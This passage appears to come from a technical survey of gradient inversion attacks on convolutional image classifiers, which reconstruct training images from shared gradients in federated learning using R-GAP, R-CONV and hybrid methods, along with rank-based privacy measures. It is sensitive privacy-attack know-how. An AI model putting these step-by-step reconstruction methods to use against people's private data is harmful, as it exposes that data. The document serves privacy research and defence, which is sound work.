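K²F ≥ H²

This condition does not depend on the number of channels, because each extra channel adds unknowns and equations in the same proportion. For 32 × 32 inputs and 5 × 5 filters, 25F must be at least 1,024, so the layer needs at least 41 filters.

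Small inputs need far fewer filters. *R-CONV* illustrates this with a 3 × 3 input and 2 × 2 filters. One filter gives four equations for the nine unknowns, and three filters give twelve. Three of the twelve are redundant, which leaves nine, so three filters are generally just enough.

Splitting the system also saves computation. Eltaras and colleagues point out that weight constraints mix the channels, so the server has to solve for all of them together. An 8 × 8 input with 128 channels then gives one system with 8,192 unknowns. Gradient constraints instead give 128 systems with 64 unknowns each, all with the same coefficients. For an input of this size, this approach needs at least eight 3 × 3 filters in the layer.

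Eltaras and colleagues conclude that gradient constraints alone are well suited to late layers but impractical for early ones, which would need too many filters.

### The effect of ReLU, stride and pooling

The number of usable weight constraints depends on the activation function. LeakyReLU and the sigmoid preserve all of them. With ReLU, a positive output still gives an equation, but an output of zero shows only that the pre-activation was at most zero.

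In the one-dimensional example, the filter (2, −1) has the pre-activations 3, −1 and 1, which ReLU turns into 3, 0 and 1. With the error signal (1, 0, −1), the server has four equations:

- 2x₁ − x₂ = 3 and 2x₃ − x₄ = 1 from the positive outputs
- x₁ − x₃ = −1 and x₂ − x₄ = −4 from the gradient

One of these is redundant, because the equations from the positive outputs and the gradient are still linearly dependent. The remaining three allow every input of the form (2 + t, 1 + 2t, 3 + t, 5 + 2t). The zero output requires the middle pre-activation, −1 + 3t, to be at most zero, so t can be any value up to 1/3. The lost equation, 2x₂ − x₃ = −1, would have forced t to be zero.

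In a larger layer, the losses can prevent unique recovery. Suppose ReLU sets half the outputs of the six-filter layer with stride 1 to zero. The server then has 2,700 weight constraints and 162 gradient constraints, too few to determine 3,072 unknowns. With an invertible activation function, the same layer has full rank.

ReLU weakens the gradient constraints less, because the server can still compute the error signal from the output. *R-CONV* can therefore recover the inputs of some ReLU layers from gradient constraints alone. A filter with no positive outputs provides no useful gradient constraints, because its equations reduce to 0 = 0.

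With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, two different negative pre-activations can give the same output but different slopes, so the server cannot compute the slope from the output alone. Eltaras and colleagues list GELU and the similar functions SiLU and Swish as limitations of their method for this reason.

Doubling the stride leaves roughly a quarter as many positions but the same number of unknowns. The layer with stride 2 in the table has only 225 positions per filter, and its system is 1,470 equations short. Extra filters can make up the shortfall. By the formula above, a layer with 4 × 4 filters and stride 2 needs at least 12 of them. Padding also helps, because it adds positions without adding unknown pixels.

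A larger stride also makes it harder to recover the image from gradient constraints alone. With stride 2, each weight in a filter is multiplied only by pixels in every second row and column. The equations for each channel therefore split into four smaller systems, and each must have enough equations. In a 5 × 5 filter, only four of the 25 weights are multiplied by pixels in even-numbered rows and columns. A 32 × 32 image has 256 such pixels per channel, so the layer needs at least 64 filters instead of 41.

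Average pooling shrinks a layer's output by replacing each small block with its mean. Chen and Campbell note that this is a convolution, but its weights are fixed, so it contributes no gradient constraints. If 2 × 2 average pooling comes directly after the six-filter layer, before the activation function, the server learns 1,350 averages instead of 5,400 outputs. These averages and the 162 gradient constraints give at most 1,512 equations for 3,072 unknowns.

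Networks more often apply the activation function before pooling, which makes recovery even harder. The averages are then no longer linear in the input, and the server cannot work out the slope at each position from a block's average.

Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each block. The server can recover that value but not which of the four positions produced it. Both kinds of constraint depend on the position, which determines which patch the output came from and where the error signal is non-zero. The six-filter layer has 1,350 blocks, so there are 4¹³⁵⁰ possible combinations of positions. Even with the right combination, the server would have at most 1,512 equations.

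## Working backwards through a whole network

The equations for a convolutional layer depend on the layers that follow, so the server has to start at the loss and work back to the data one layer at a time. An error at one layer affects the equations for every layer before it.

Zhu and Blaschko published R-GAP (recursive gradient attack on privacy), the first closed-form procedure of this kind that works for both convolutional and fully connected layers, with or without biases.

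### Finding the last error signal

R-GAP applies to a single image and a classifier with two classes. The last layer is one neuron with weights v and input h, and the label y is 1 or −1. The margin, μ = y(v · h), is positive if the network classifies the image correctly. The loss and its derivative are

ℓ = log(1 + e^(−μ))  and  dℓ/dμ = −1/(1 + e^μ)

The neuron's error signal is δ = y × dℓ/dμ, and its weight gradient is δh. The server knows neither μ nor δ at first. But it can multiply each weight by its derivative and add up the results, which gives

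v · ∂ℓ/∂v = δ(v · h) = μ × dℓ/dμ = −μ/(1 + e^μ)

The server knows the left side of the equation, so μ is the only unknown, and the server can solve for it numerically. If the network misclassified the image, exactly one value of μ fits. If it classified the image correctly, two values usually fit, and the server has to consider both.

The label can be recovered from the signs in the last layer's gradient. After ReLU or a sigmoid, h has no negative entries, and dℓ/dμ is always negative, so every non-zero entry of the gradient has the opposite sign to y.

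In a network without biases that uses only ReLU or LeakyReLU, the inner product of weights and gradient is the same at every layer. At any layer, it equals the sum of δ_j a_j over the layer's outputs, where a_j is an output before activation and δ_j is the derivative of the loss with respect to a_j. By the chain rule, δ_j is σ′(a_j) times the derivative of the loss with respect to σ(a_j). Since both activation functions satisfy σ(a) = σ′(a) × a, each term δ_j a_j equals σ(a_j) times the derivative of the loss with respect to σ(a_j). The sum of these terms is the inner product at the next layer, whose inputs are the σ(a_j).

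This equality lets the server check its calculation, but it adds no information about μ. The equality fails if the network has sigmoids or non-zero biases, but this does not stop the attack, because the algorithm computes μ from the last layer alone. If the last layer has a bias, the server does not need μ, because the bias gradient is δ.

An appendix to the R-GAP paper misprints the derivative dℓ/dμ as −μ/(1 + e^μ), which is μ times the derivative. The main text gives this product correctly.

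### Recovering one layer after another

The one-dimensional example from the previous section shows the whole procedure. The input is (2, 1, 3, 5), and the filter (2, −1) produces the pre-activations 3, −1 and 1. A LeakyReLU that halves negative values turns these into (3, −0.5, 1). The last layer has the weights (−1, 2, 3) and no bias, so the score is −3 − 1 + 3 = −1. The label is 1, so the network misclassifies the input and μ = −1.

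The server receives the gradient (−2.193, 0.366, −0.731) for the last layer and (−5.848, −12.428) for the filter. If it knows the label, it can proceed as follows:

1. It computes the inner product of the last layer's weights and gradient, 2.193 + 0.731 − 2.193 = 0.731. The filter gives the same number, 2 × (−5.848) + 12.428 = 0.731.
2. It solves −μ/(1 + e^μ) = 0.731 and obtains μ = −1. The last error signal is therefore −1/(1 + e^(−1)) = −0.731.
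3. It divides the last layer's gradient by −0.731 and obtains that layer's input, (3, −0.5, 1).
4. It inverts the LeakyReLU to get the pre-activations (3, −1, 1). The slopes are 1, 0.5 and 1.
5. It multiplies the last layer's weights by −0.731 and by these slopes. The result, (0.731, −0.731, −2.193), is the filter's error signal.
6. It combines three weight constraints with two gradient constraints and solves them for the input, (2, 1, 3, 5).

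With the misprinted derivative, the error signal in the second step would be +0.731, and the third step would return (−3, 0.5, −1).

In a deeper network, the server repeats the last three steps for each earlier layer. R-GAP solves each system with the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse. If rounding makes the equations slightly inconsistent, the pseudoinverse gives the least-squares solution, which minimises the sum of squared errors in the equations. If many inputs satisfy the equations equally well, it gives the one whose entries have the smallest sum of squares.

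The smallest solution is rarely the real input because it leaves out every pattern that the equations do not constrain. The server then uses this incomplete result to set up the equations for the preceding layer.

### R-GAP against gradient matching

Zhu and Blaschko compared R-GAP with the 2019 form of gradient matching on two convolutional networks with random weights. In the first, CNN6, every layer has enough independent equations. The second, CNN6-d, is the same network with only 20 filters in its second layer, which makes its equations rank-deficient. They gave gradient matching the correct labels. The table shows the mean squared errors for CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 colour photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

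| Network and images | R-GAP | Gradient matching | Smoother of the two results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN6, CIFAR-10 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.0069 |
| CNN6-d, CIFAR-10 | 1.4 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| CNN6, MNIST | 0.00019 | 0.00042 | 0.00014 |
| CNN6-d, MNIST | 0.0090 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |

R-GAP was more accurate on CNN6, but far from exact on the photographs. For pixel values between 0 and 1, an error of 0.010 corresponds to 20 dB. Zhu and Blaschko say differences become invisible at an error of about 0.0001. Full rank guarantees a unique solution in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors still accumulate from layer to layer.

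On CNN6-d, R-GAP's error of 1.4 is worse than that of a guess made without any attack, since a uniform grey image with every pixel at 0.5 has an error of at most 0.25. Part of the reason is probably that the inverse of LeakyReLU divides negative values by a small slope. With a slope of 0.01, this magnifies any error in those values a hundredfold.

Gradient matching did almost as well on CNN6-d as on CNN6 for the photographs. It adjusts the image itself, so the intermediate values are always ones that the first layer can produce. R-GAP solves for the second layer's input without this restriction and can return values that no image would produce.

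For the last column of the table, Zhu and Blaschko ran both attacks on each image and kept the result that changed less under smoothing, since failed reconstructions tend to contain speckled noise. On CNN6 this choice had a lower average error than either method alone, so each method must have given the lower error on some images.

The ranking can also depend on the activation function. In the LeNet experiments described earlier, gradient matching did better with sigmoids and R-GAP did better with LeakyReLU. On the same networks, Zhu and Blaschko used R-GAP's result as the starting point for gradient matching. With sigmoids, this lowered R-GAP's error from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ using 8% of the usual number of iterations. With LeakyReLU, it raised the error from 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 4.8 × 10⁻⁴. The optimiser caused this increase, not the gradient, because the search started almost exactly at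 the real image and moved away from it.

### Passing back only the error signal

R-GAP needs the pre-activations for its weight constraints, and ReLU destroys some of them. *R-CONV* avoids this by using only gradient constraints. The server needs the slope of the activation function for these constraints, but not the function's inverse.

The method starts at the first fully connected layer, which must have biases:

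1. The bias gradient gives this layer's error signal, and division gives its input h.
2. The server passes the error signal back through the weights and the slopes, which it works out from h, to get the error signal of the preceding convolutional layer.
3. With this error signal as coefficients, it solves the gradient constraints for the convolutional layer's input, one channel at a time.
4. It repeats the second and third steps for each earlier convolutional layer.

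Because the method starts from a bias gradient, it does not need μ and works for any number of classes.

ReLU fits this scheme because its output always determines its slope. The paper also lists slope formulas for other functions, but its entry for softplus, log(1 + e^a), is wrong. The correct slope for an output h is 1 − e^(−h), which equals 0.5 at a = 0, whereas the printed formula gives 1.

The step-by-step calculation fails for GELU and SiLU because, as described earlier, a negative output does not determine the slope. With GELU, for example, an output of about −0.154 can come from a pre-activation of −0.5, where the slope is 0.13, or about −1.05, where it is −0.09. But only negative outputs are ambiguous, and each has just two candidate pre-activations, so this failure does not prove that several images share the gradient.

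*R-CONV* also claims to cover residual networks, in which a skip connection adds a block's input to its output. The server adds the derivatives that arrive through the block and through the skip connection. This is correct, and using only the error signal is an advantage here because a weight constraint for the block's last layer would require that layer's own output, while the server has only the sum of that output and the block's input. The paper reports no experiment on a residual network.

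The gradient constraints in *R-CONV* are a subset of the equations in R-GAP, so in exact arithmetic R-CONV cannot recover anything that R-GAP's full system leaves undetermined. This also holds for networks with ReLU, because R-GAP can also drop the constraints for zero outputs and keep the rest. Where R-CONV does better on the same network, the reason must be numerical. It avoids inverting the activation functions and solves smaller systems.

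### Testing the reported accuracy and speed

*R-CONV* compares its method with R-GAP on CIFAR-10 and with gradient matching on MNIST and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. For each comparison, the averages cover only the images shown in one figure.

| Comparison | Method | Mean squared error | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With R-GAP | *R-CONV* | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 |
| With R-GAP | R-GAP | 0.0056 | 232 |
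| With gradient matching | *R-CONV* | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.3 |
| With gradient matching | Gradient matching | 0.093 | 61 |

The methods attacked different networks. R-GAP attacked CNN6, while the new method attacked a version with 3 filters instead of 128 in the last convolutional layer. Gradient matching attacked LeNet, while the new method attacked a LeNet with fewer parameters. Part of the new method's speed advantage may come from using smaller networks. The figures also include ReLU networks, which put both older methods at a disadvantage.

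The smaller CNN6 supports the paper's claim that an attack on some layers needs less than 5% of the constraints that earlier work counted, since three filters are 2.3% of 128. But this holds only for layers with small inputs. For example, three 3 × 3 filters give 27 equations per channel, too few for any input larger than 5 × 5.

The paper's PSNR values are about 48 dB too high. It gives 114.7 dB for an error of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, but for pixel values between 0 and 1 the correct figure is 66.6 dB. The difference is 20 log₁₀ 255 = 48.1 dB, which would result if the peak value were set to 255 while errors were measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

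The errors must be on that smaller scale, because the paper describes gradient matching's images as visibly poor. On a scale from 0 to 255, its error of 0.093 would be a typical deviation of 0.3 grey levels, which nobody could see. The correction leaves the ranking unchanged, with about 67 and 102 dB for the two *R-CONV* results, 29 dB for R-GAP and 14 dB for gradient matching.

### Checking the recoveries with ReLU

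The reported recoveries with ReLU are harder to accept. If the first layer has too few equations, the later layers cannot make up for it, so the first layer needs the closest check.

The caption to the paper's network diagrams gives the example of a first layer with twelve 5 × 5 filters and stride 2. For a 32 × 32 colour image, this layer has 25 × 12 = 300 gradient constraints per channel for 1,024 unknowns, so gradient constraints alone cannot determine the image.

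Adding the weight constraints from positive outputs would probably not be enough either. With two rows and columns of padding on each side, the layer has 256 positions and 3,072 outputs. There are 900 gradient constraints across the three channels, and at least 12 of them are redundant once the positive outputs are included. At least 2,184 outputs, or 71%, would therefore have to be positive, but on average only half are when the weights are drawn randomly and symmetrically around zero.

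Other images then produce exactly the same gradient, as with any rank-deficient first layer. The zero outputs do not rule out these images, because a small enough change to the image keeps every negative pre-activation negative.

*R-CONV* nevertheless reports high-quality reconstructions with ReLU and describes its networks as having few parameters. For the first layer in the caption, an average error of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ is plausible only if an unusually large share of the layer's outputs were positive. The networks with ReLU may have had a wider first layer than the caption shows.

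The 2025 extension supports this doubt. For recovery from gradient constraints alone, Eltaras and colleagues give the same condition as the previous section. It requires 41 such filters even at stride 1, but the caption's layer has only 12. The method's recovery of ReLU inputs is sound when a layer has enough filters, but the published experiments do not show that ordinary first layers have enough.

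### A hybrid for larger images

The required number of filters grows with the area of the image. By the same rule, a layer with 5 × 5 filters would need 164 of them for a 64 × 64 image and 502 for a 112 × 112 image. Weight constraints scale better, because a larger image gives a layer more outputs. With stride 2 and suitable padding, a layer has about a quarter as many positions as the image has pixels, so 12 filters give roughly as many outputs as a colour image of any size has values.

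Eltaras and colleagues therefore use gradient constraints in the late layers and switch to weight constraints in the early ones. After the switch, the server no longer needs the error signal, only the recovered output of each layer.

The switch again requires an invertible activation function, so the hybrid excludes ReLU, GELU and SiLU. Eltaras and colleagues acknowledge that their extensions require fully invertible functions. Their formula for the early layers also mistakenly subtracts the bias after inverting the convolution. The server has to subtract it from the pre-activation before inverting the convolution.

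They tested the hybrid on photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, using a LeNet with extra filters. The hybrid used gradient constraints for the last two convolutional layers and weight constraints for the first two. They describe the 64 × 64 reconstructions as nearly perfect and the 112 × 112 ones as somewhat degraded, but both as better than R-GAP's. They show these results as pictures and give no error values.

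The paper says that R-GAP relies solely on weight constraints, but R-GAP's published algorithm uses both kinds of constraint. In exact arithmetic, the hybrid therefore uses no information that R-GAP doesn't, and its advantage is computational. A 112 × 112 colour image has 37,632 unknown values, and a full matrix with that many rows and columns has 1.4 billion entries. Splitting the late layers into channels avoids large systems there, but at the first layer the hybrid still has to solve for the whole image at once.

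### Choosing among many solutions

When a layer has too few equations to determine a unique answer, Chen and Campbell start from the smallest solution, as R-GAP does. Every other solution is this one plus a pattern that has no effect on the equations. They propose using gradient matching to choose a better solution.

For each convolutional layer, their method searches for an input that satisfies the layer's equations and minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

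- The cosine distance between the candidate's gradient and the observed one, which compares their directions but not their sizes. The gradient covers the current layer and all later ones.
- The total variation of the candidate, which is small when neighbouring values are similar.

Searches that satisfied the equations exactly converged slowly, so in their experiments Chen and Campbell penalized violations of the equations instead. With this penalty, the result can fall outside the solution family.

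The tests used networks with one to three convolutional layers, tanh activations and a final fully connected layer with a bias. Each figure below is the mean squared error averaged over the same two CIFAR-10 images. The last column gives the error for gradient matching with the same distance and smoothness terms but without the layer equations.

| Convolutional layers | R-GAP | Hybrid | Gradient matching |
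|---|---|---|---|
| One, full rank | below 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.229 |
| One, rank-deficient | 0.0346 | 0.0051 | 0.326 |
| Two, both full rank | below 0.0001 | 0.0020 | 0.230 |
| Two, first rank-deficient | 0.0429 | 0.0417 | 0.508 |
| Three, second rank-deficient | 0.0406 | 0.0139 | 0.218 |

Over all ten tests, including two on trained networks, the hybrid had a lower error than R-GAP in six and a higher error in four. Its error was higher on both networks with full rank, because there the equations already determine the image and a preference for smoothness can only remove real detail.

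Gradient matching cannot explain the largest improvement, which is in the second row. That network has a single convolutional layer followed directly by a fully connected layer with a bias, so the server knows the pre-activations and the error signal up to rounding. Every image that satisfies the convolutional layer's equations produces the same outputs and the same gradient as the real one, so the cosine distance is zero for all of them and cannot distinguish between them.

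The drop in error from 0.0346 to 0.0051 must therefore come from the smoothness term. Photographs are usually smooth, so smoothness is a good guess, but it is outside knowledge and does not make the recovery unique. The same term could make the result worse for a table of patient records, where neighbouring entries need not be similar.

Gradient matching can help in a deeper network when the input recovered for a later layer is wrong. The equations for the current layer then contain errors, and their solutions no longer reproduce the observed gradient. The real input still does, so gradient matching can correct part of the error if its search is not restricted to those solutions. This may have contributed to the improvement in the last row of the table.

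The hybrid was more accurate than gradient matching with the smoothness term in all ten tests. It also beat the 2019 form, whose error exceeded 10¹⁷ on one network. Chen and Campbell ran that form for only 300 iterations, compared with 1,200 in the original image experiments, so their comparison may understate how well it can perform. Their PSNR values are 48 dB too high, as are those in *R-CONV*.

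They also trained two networks with three convolutional layers on pictures of cars and birds, then tried to recover images that the networks had not seen. They report that all methods did worse than before training. Their figures show this clearly for one network, where R-GAP's error rose from 0.055 to 0.217 and the hybrid's from 0.061 to 0.345. On the other network, R-GAP's error fell slightly, from 0.041 to 0.034, while the hybrid's doubled to 0.029. With two images per network, differences of that size may be chance.

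## Does the rank of the equations predict recovery?

Unique recovery is impossible if a network's first layer has too few independent equations, but it may still be possible if the shortage is in a later layer. Zhu and Blaschko, and later Chen and Campbell, each condensed the equations of all the layers into a single number meant to measure how exposed a network is. Both numbers are informative for small networks but don't reliably predict how well an attack will do on a deep one.

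### The rank analysis index

For layer i, let N_i be the number of input values, G_i the number of gradient constraints (one per weight) and O_i the number of weight constraints (one per output). Zhu and Blaschko define the rank analysis index as

RA_i = N_i − G_i − O_i − V_i

where V_i is the number of virtual constraints, which are equations that layer i inherits from the layers before it. The index of the whole network is the largest RA_i of any layer, because the layer with the worst shortage limits the recovery. A positive index means that full recovery is impossible. A negative index means that it is possible if the equations are independent.

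Virtual constraints arise when an earlier layer has more outputs than inputs. Suppose the first layer computes three outputs from two inputs:

z₁ = x₁,  z₂ = x₂,  z₃ = x₁ + x₂

Without an activation function, these outputs are the second layer's input, and they satisfy z₁ + z₂ − z₃ = 0 for every x. The server can derive this equation from the first layer's weights alone and add it to the second layer's system.

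The general derivation splits the weight matrix W into an invertible block W₊ and the remaining rows W₋, with outputs z₊ and z₋. Since x = W₊⁻¹z₊, the remaining outputs must satisfy

z₋ = W₋W₊⁻¹z₊

This gives one equation for each output in excess of the number of inputs. Biases only add known constants.

An activation function makes these equations non-linear. With a LeakyReLU that halves negative values, the input (2, −3) gives the pre-activations (2, −3, −1), and the second layer receives (2, −1.5, −0.5). The equation fails for these values, because 2 − 1.5 + 0.5 is 1, not 0. It still holds for the pre-activations, but the server can't compute them without the signs of the second layer's inputs, which it is still solving for. R-GAP therefore leaves virtual constraints out of its linear systems. Gradient matching satisfies them automatically because it adjusts only the image.

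Zhu and Blaschko estimate the number of virtual constraints as

V_i ≈ Σ_(n<i) [ max(O_n − N_n, 0) − max(N_n − G_n − O_n, 0) ]

The first term counts the surplus outputs of earlier layers, and the second subtracts their shortages, so V_i can be negative. The layer next to the data has no virtual constraints. The paper states that this is why layers near the data usually have a smaller index, but by its own formula fewer constraints make the index larger.

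### Five networks and the number of parameters

Zhu and Blaschko tested the index by running gradient matching on five networks with CIFAR-10 images.

| Index | Mean squared error | Where equations are short |
|---|---|---|
| −484 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ | Nowhere |
| 405 | 0.056 | Near the data |
| 405 | 0.063 | Near the data |
| −208 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | Intermediate layer, but virtual constraints fill the gap |
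| 316 | 0.013 | Intermediate layer, even with virtual constraints |

The sign of the index separates the good reconstructions from the poor ones in all five cases. The fourth network also supports the idea of virtual constraints, because its intermediate layer would have too few equations without them.

The size of the index is harder to interpret. The two networks with negative indices should both allow exact recovery, but their errors differ by a factor of about 64,000. Among the other three, the error is lower at an index of 316 than at 405, but the shortage of equations is also in a different place. The index is the number of patterns the equations miss, not how much of the image those patterns make up. A photograph would change far less if it lost 400 fine checkerboard patterns than if it lost its overall brightness.

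Zhu and Blaschko acknowledge part of this in an appendix, where they say the index is an upper bound on privacy risk and does not predict the quality of any one reconstruction.

These tests also show why architecture matters more than the number of parameters. Extra weights in later layers could not make up for a shortage of equations in layers near the data. Many of those weights add no new information, because each additional neuron in a fully connected layer provides another copy of the same input. Widening every layer lowers the index, but widening only a layer that already has enough equations does not change the index.

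*Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (2021) reports that errors accumulate from layer to layer in R-GAP, so its reconstructions get worse as networks get deeper, even though deeper networks have more parameters.

*SoK* (2024), a survey with its own experiments, describes a more extreme case. Gradient matching on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, worked better with the gradient of one block than with the full gradient, although that block holds only 2.27% of the parameters. LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference (zero for identical images), fell from 0.205 to 0.088. The full gradient includes the block's gradient and so contains at least as much information, so the search must have been easier with the smaller target.

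The same survey changed one feature at a time in a small convolutional network, which allows a rough check of the counting argument. Reducing the kernels from 3 × 3 to 1 × 1, which leaves fewer weights and so fewer gradient constraints, raised the LPIPS error from 0.004 to 0.151. Removing ReLU instead, which makes more weight constraints available, lowered the error to 0.001. But counting equations does not explain why increasing the padding from one to three raised the error to 0.051, since padding adds outputs and therefore equations.

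### Cutting skip connections

How a skip connection changes the equations depends on how many layers it passes over.

If a skip connection passes over one layer with no activation function, the output is f = Wx + x = (W + I)x, where I is the identity matrix. The layer has the same number of outputs and weights as before, so the count does not change.

If it passes over two layers, the block computes

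h = W₁x  and  f = W₂h + x

The unknowns are x and h. The equations come from the outputs f, the gradient constraints from W₂, and h = W₁x. The last supplies one equation for each entry of h, so the entries of h cancel from the count. The block has enough equations if the number of outputs plus the number of weights in the second layer is at least the number of entries in x, however narrow the middle layer is.

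For example, let x = (3, 1), let the middle layer compute the single value x₁ + x₂ = 4, and let the last layer multiply it by 1 and by 2. Without a skip connection the outputs are (4, 8), which reveal only the sum of the inputs. With one they are (7, 9), which gives two independent equations:

2x₁ + x₂ = 7  and  2x₁ + 3x₂ = 9

The only solution is (3, 1). The skip connection has carried the input past the bottleneck.

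Zhu and Blaschko used gradient matching to compare networks with and without skip connections. A skip connection over one layer made no difference, while one around a bottleneck allowed full recovery. Where the equations already had full rank, adding a skip connection still improved the recovered image slightly, which they attribute to easier optimisation.

They then used the index to make a trained ResNet-18 harder to attack. Removing the skip connection of its third residual block raised the index substantially. The reconstruction error nearly tripled and varied more between images, while the network classified CIFAR-10 images at least as accurately as before. As a control, they removed the skip connection of the eighth block, which left the index unchanged and barely changed the error.

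The control is not decisive, because the eighth block is also much further from the image than the third. *SoK* reports that cutting any skip connection in ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 makes reconstruction significantly worse, and that cuts near the image do the most damage. Distance from the image, rather than rank, could therefore explain the difference between the two blocks. Cutting a connection near the image without changing the index would distinguish the two explanations.

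*SoK* attributes the effect to the additional paths along which derivatives flow back, which it says make the gradient more informative. But these paths change the gradient's values without adding entries, so the explanation does not show that more images can be recovered uniquely.

On ResNet-101, a much deeper network, the index did not distinguish between versions. Zhu and Blaschko could not raise the index by removing any single connection, because the network has so many redundant equations.

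| Network | Index | Accuracy | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | −1.4 × 10⁴ | 91.0% | 0.96 |
| Without the third block's skip connection | −1.4 × 10⁴ | 90.4% | 1.8 |
| Without the first block's skip connection | −1.4 × 10⁴ | 90.2% | 1.3 |

They conclude that reducing redundancy also protects deep networks. The results don't support this, because the errors are so large that the attack had already failed on the original network, whichever way the pixels were scaled. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the errors are well above 0.25, the largest error that a uniform mid-grey image could give. If the images were first rescaled to unit variance, as is common, guessing the average colour would give an error of about 1.

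The strongly negative index is also doubtful here, because the formula counts every output as an equation, but an output that is zero after ReLU gives only an inequality. Even if the gradient does determine the image, as the index implies, the index did not predict what this attack could recover.

### Chen and Campbell's security measure

Chen and Campbell proposed a different number for a network with d convolutional layers:

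c = Σ_i ((d − i + 1)/d) × (r_i − N_i)

Here r_i is the rank of layer i's equations and N_i is again the number of unknowns. Each term is zero if the layer has full rank and negative otherwise. The best score for an attacker is therefore zero, and a more negative score should mean a safer network. Fully connected layers do not contribute to the score, because division recovers their inputs.

The measure differs from the rank analysis index in three respects, each for a stated reason:

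- It uses the actual rank, because some equations may be redundant.
- It gives more weight to layers near the image, because later layers are unlikely to replace information lost there. In a network with three convolutional layers, the weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3.
- It leaves out virtual constraints. Chen and Campbell argue that these become redundant if the server solves all the layers jointly, and they saw very little improvement when they added them to their attack's objective.

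Using the true rank is a clear improvement, because the rank analysis index counts redundant equations as if they were independent. As described earlier, a layer with F filters generally has F² redundant equations.

The argument against virtual constraints is weaker. When the server solves the layers jointly, it writes every intermediate value in terms of the image, so virtual constraints hold automatically. But the measure adds up the shortages of separate layers, so leaving out virtual constraints overstates the shortage.

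The table lists Chen and Campbell's measure and the rank analysis index calculated from the layer sizes for the eight untrained networks they tested. Gradient matching here includes the smoothness term, and all errors are averages over two images.

| Missing equations, by layer | Security measure | Rank analysis index | R-GAP error | Gradient-matching error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2,490 | below 0.0001 | 0.229 |
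| 0 / 0 | 0 | −2,490 | below 0.0001 | 0.230 |
| 1,470 | −1,470 | 1,434 | 0.035 | 0.326 |
| 1,470 / 1,050 | −1,995 | 2,475 | 0.052 | 0.474 |
| 2,146 / 0 | −2,146 | 2,145 | 0.043 | 0.508 |
| 0 / 4,533 | −2,266 | 2,196 | 0.053 | 0.409 |
| 0 / 3,965 / 386 | −2,772 | 1,989 | 0.055 | 0.426 |
| 0 / 9,316 / 0 | −6,211 | −192 | 0.041 | 0.218 |

For R-GAP, which solves one layer at a time, the security measure predicts recovery fairly well. Only the two networks with scores of zero allow nearly exact recovery, and the error tends to rise as the score falls. Chen and Campbell note that the relation is not strictly monotonic.

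The last network is the biggest exception. It is by far the safest of the eight by the security measure, but gradient matching had its lowest error there. The 2019 form of gradient matching, which has no smoothness term, also did best on this network, with an error of 0.095 compared with at least 0.86 on the other seven. Chen and Campbell describe its images as good reconstructions with artefacts.

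Virtual constraints explain the exception. The network's first layer turns the image's 3,072 values into 12,544 outputs, so these outputs must satisfy 9,472 equations among themselves, enough to cover the second layer's shortage of 9,316. Gradient matching can use these equations, but R-GAP cannot. The evidence is limited because there were only two images per network and gradient matching with the smoothness term produced poor images throughout. Still, the three networks with negative indices have the three lowest errors in the last column.

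The index is also slightly wrong about this network. The second layer has 5 × 5 filters and moves two positions at a time across a 28 × 28 input, so it never reaches the input's last row or column. The image's last row and column affect only those unused values. These 63 of the 1,024 pixels therefore have no influence on the network's output or the gradient, so no attack can recover them from the gradient. A count of equations misses this because the surplus of equations for the other pixels makes the total large enough.

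Neither number reflects the effect of training well. For each of two networks, the security measure was the same before and after training, although R-GAP became much less accurate on one of them.

### Whether the index undervalues gradient constraints

*R-CONV* also criticizes Zhu and Blaschko's risk estimates, arguing that they are inaccurate because they undervalue gradient constraints. Eltaras and colleagues repeat the objection.

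Zhu and Blaschko's formula mostly answers this, because their index already reflects the importance of gradient constraints in later layers. The formula subtracts one gradient constraint for every weight, at every layer. In the eighth network above, the second layer has 2,400 gradient constraints and only 864 weight constraints. Without the gradient constraints, its index would be 2,208 instead of −192. Zhu and Blaschko also rely on gradient constraints to analyze skip connections, pointing out that residual blocks that shrink the image have many more of them in the last layer than in the first.

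The attack that used less than 5% of the usual constraints is also consistent with the index, because it applied to a late layer with far more equations than it needed. Removing surplus equations there does not necessarily change the index, which depends on the layer with the worst shortage.

The objection does apply to two parts of the method. When Zhu and Blaschko estimate virtual constraints, they ignore the gradient constraints of earlier layers because these had no evident effect in their experiments. They also count all of a ReLU layer's outputs, although they acknowledge that each zero removes an equation. *R-CONV* counts only the outputs whose pre-activations the server can reconstruct, which is more accurate for ReLU networks and makes gradient constraints a larger share of the total.

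### Enough equations, full rank and good conditioning

A system can have enough equations but lack full rank, and even a full-rank system can be too sensitive to errors to be useful. Three pairs of equations in two unknowns, each with true values x = 1 and y = 2, illustrate these differences.

```
redundant            badly conditioned        well conditioned
 x +  y = 3           x +      y = 3           x + y =  3
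2x + 2y = 6           x + 1.001y = 3.002       x − y = −1
```

The redundant pair has as many equations as unknowns, but the second equation only repeats the first, so (1, 2) and (0, 3) both satisfy the pair.

The badly conditioned pair has full rank, and (1, 2) is its only solution. But if an error of 0.001 changes 3.002 to 3.003, the solution becomes (0, 3). The condition number of this pair is about 4,000. The well-conditioned pair has a condition number of 1, and the same error moves its solution only to (1.0005, 1.9995).

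The rank analysis index checks only whether there are enough equations, while the security measure also checks for redundancy. Neither takes conditioning into account, which Chen and Campbell list as a limitation of their measure. On a computer, rank and conditioning are not fully separate, because the computed rank depends on how small a number must be before the software treats it as zero.

The LeNet experiments show how conditioning affects a layer-by-layer attack. The condition numbers of the three convolutional layers were about 18,000, 6,100 and 32 with sigmoids, and about 1,200, 1,300 and 14 with LeakyReLU. Multiplying the three numbers gives a rough worst case for how much an error can grow on its way back to the image, which is a factor of 3.6 billion with sigmoids and 22 million with LeakyReLU. Real errors rarely grow by the full factor, but R-GAP was indeed far less accurate with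 sigmoids.

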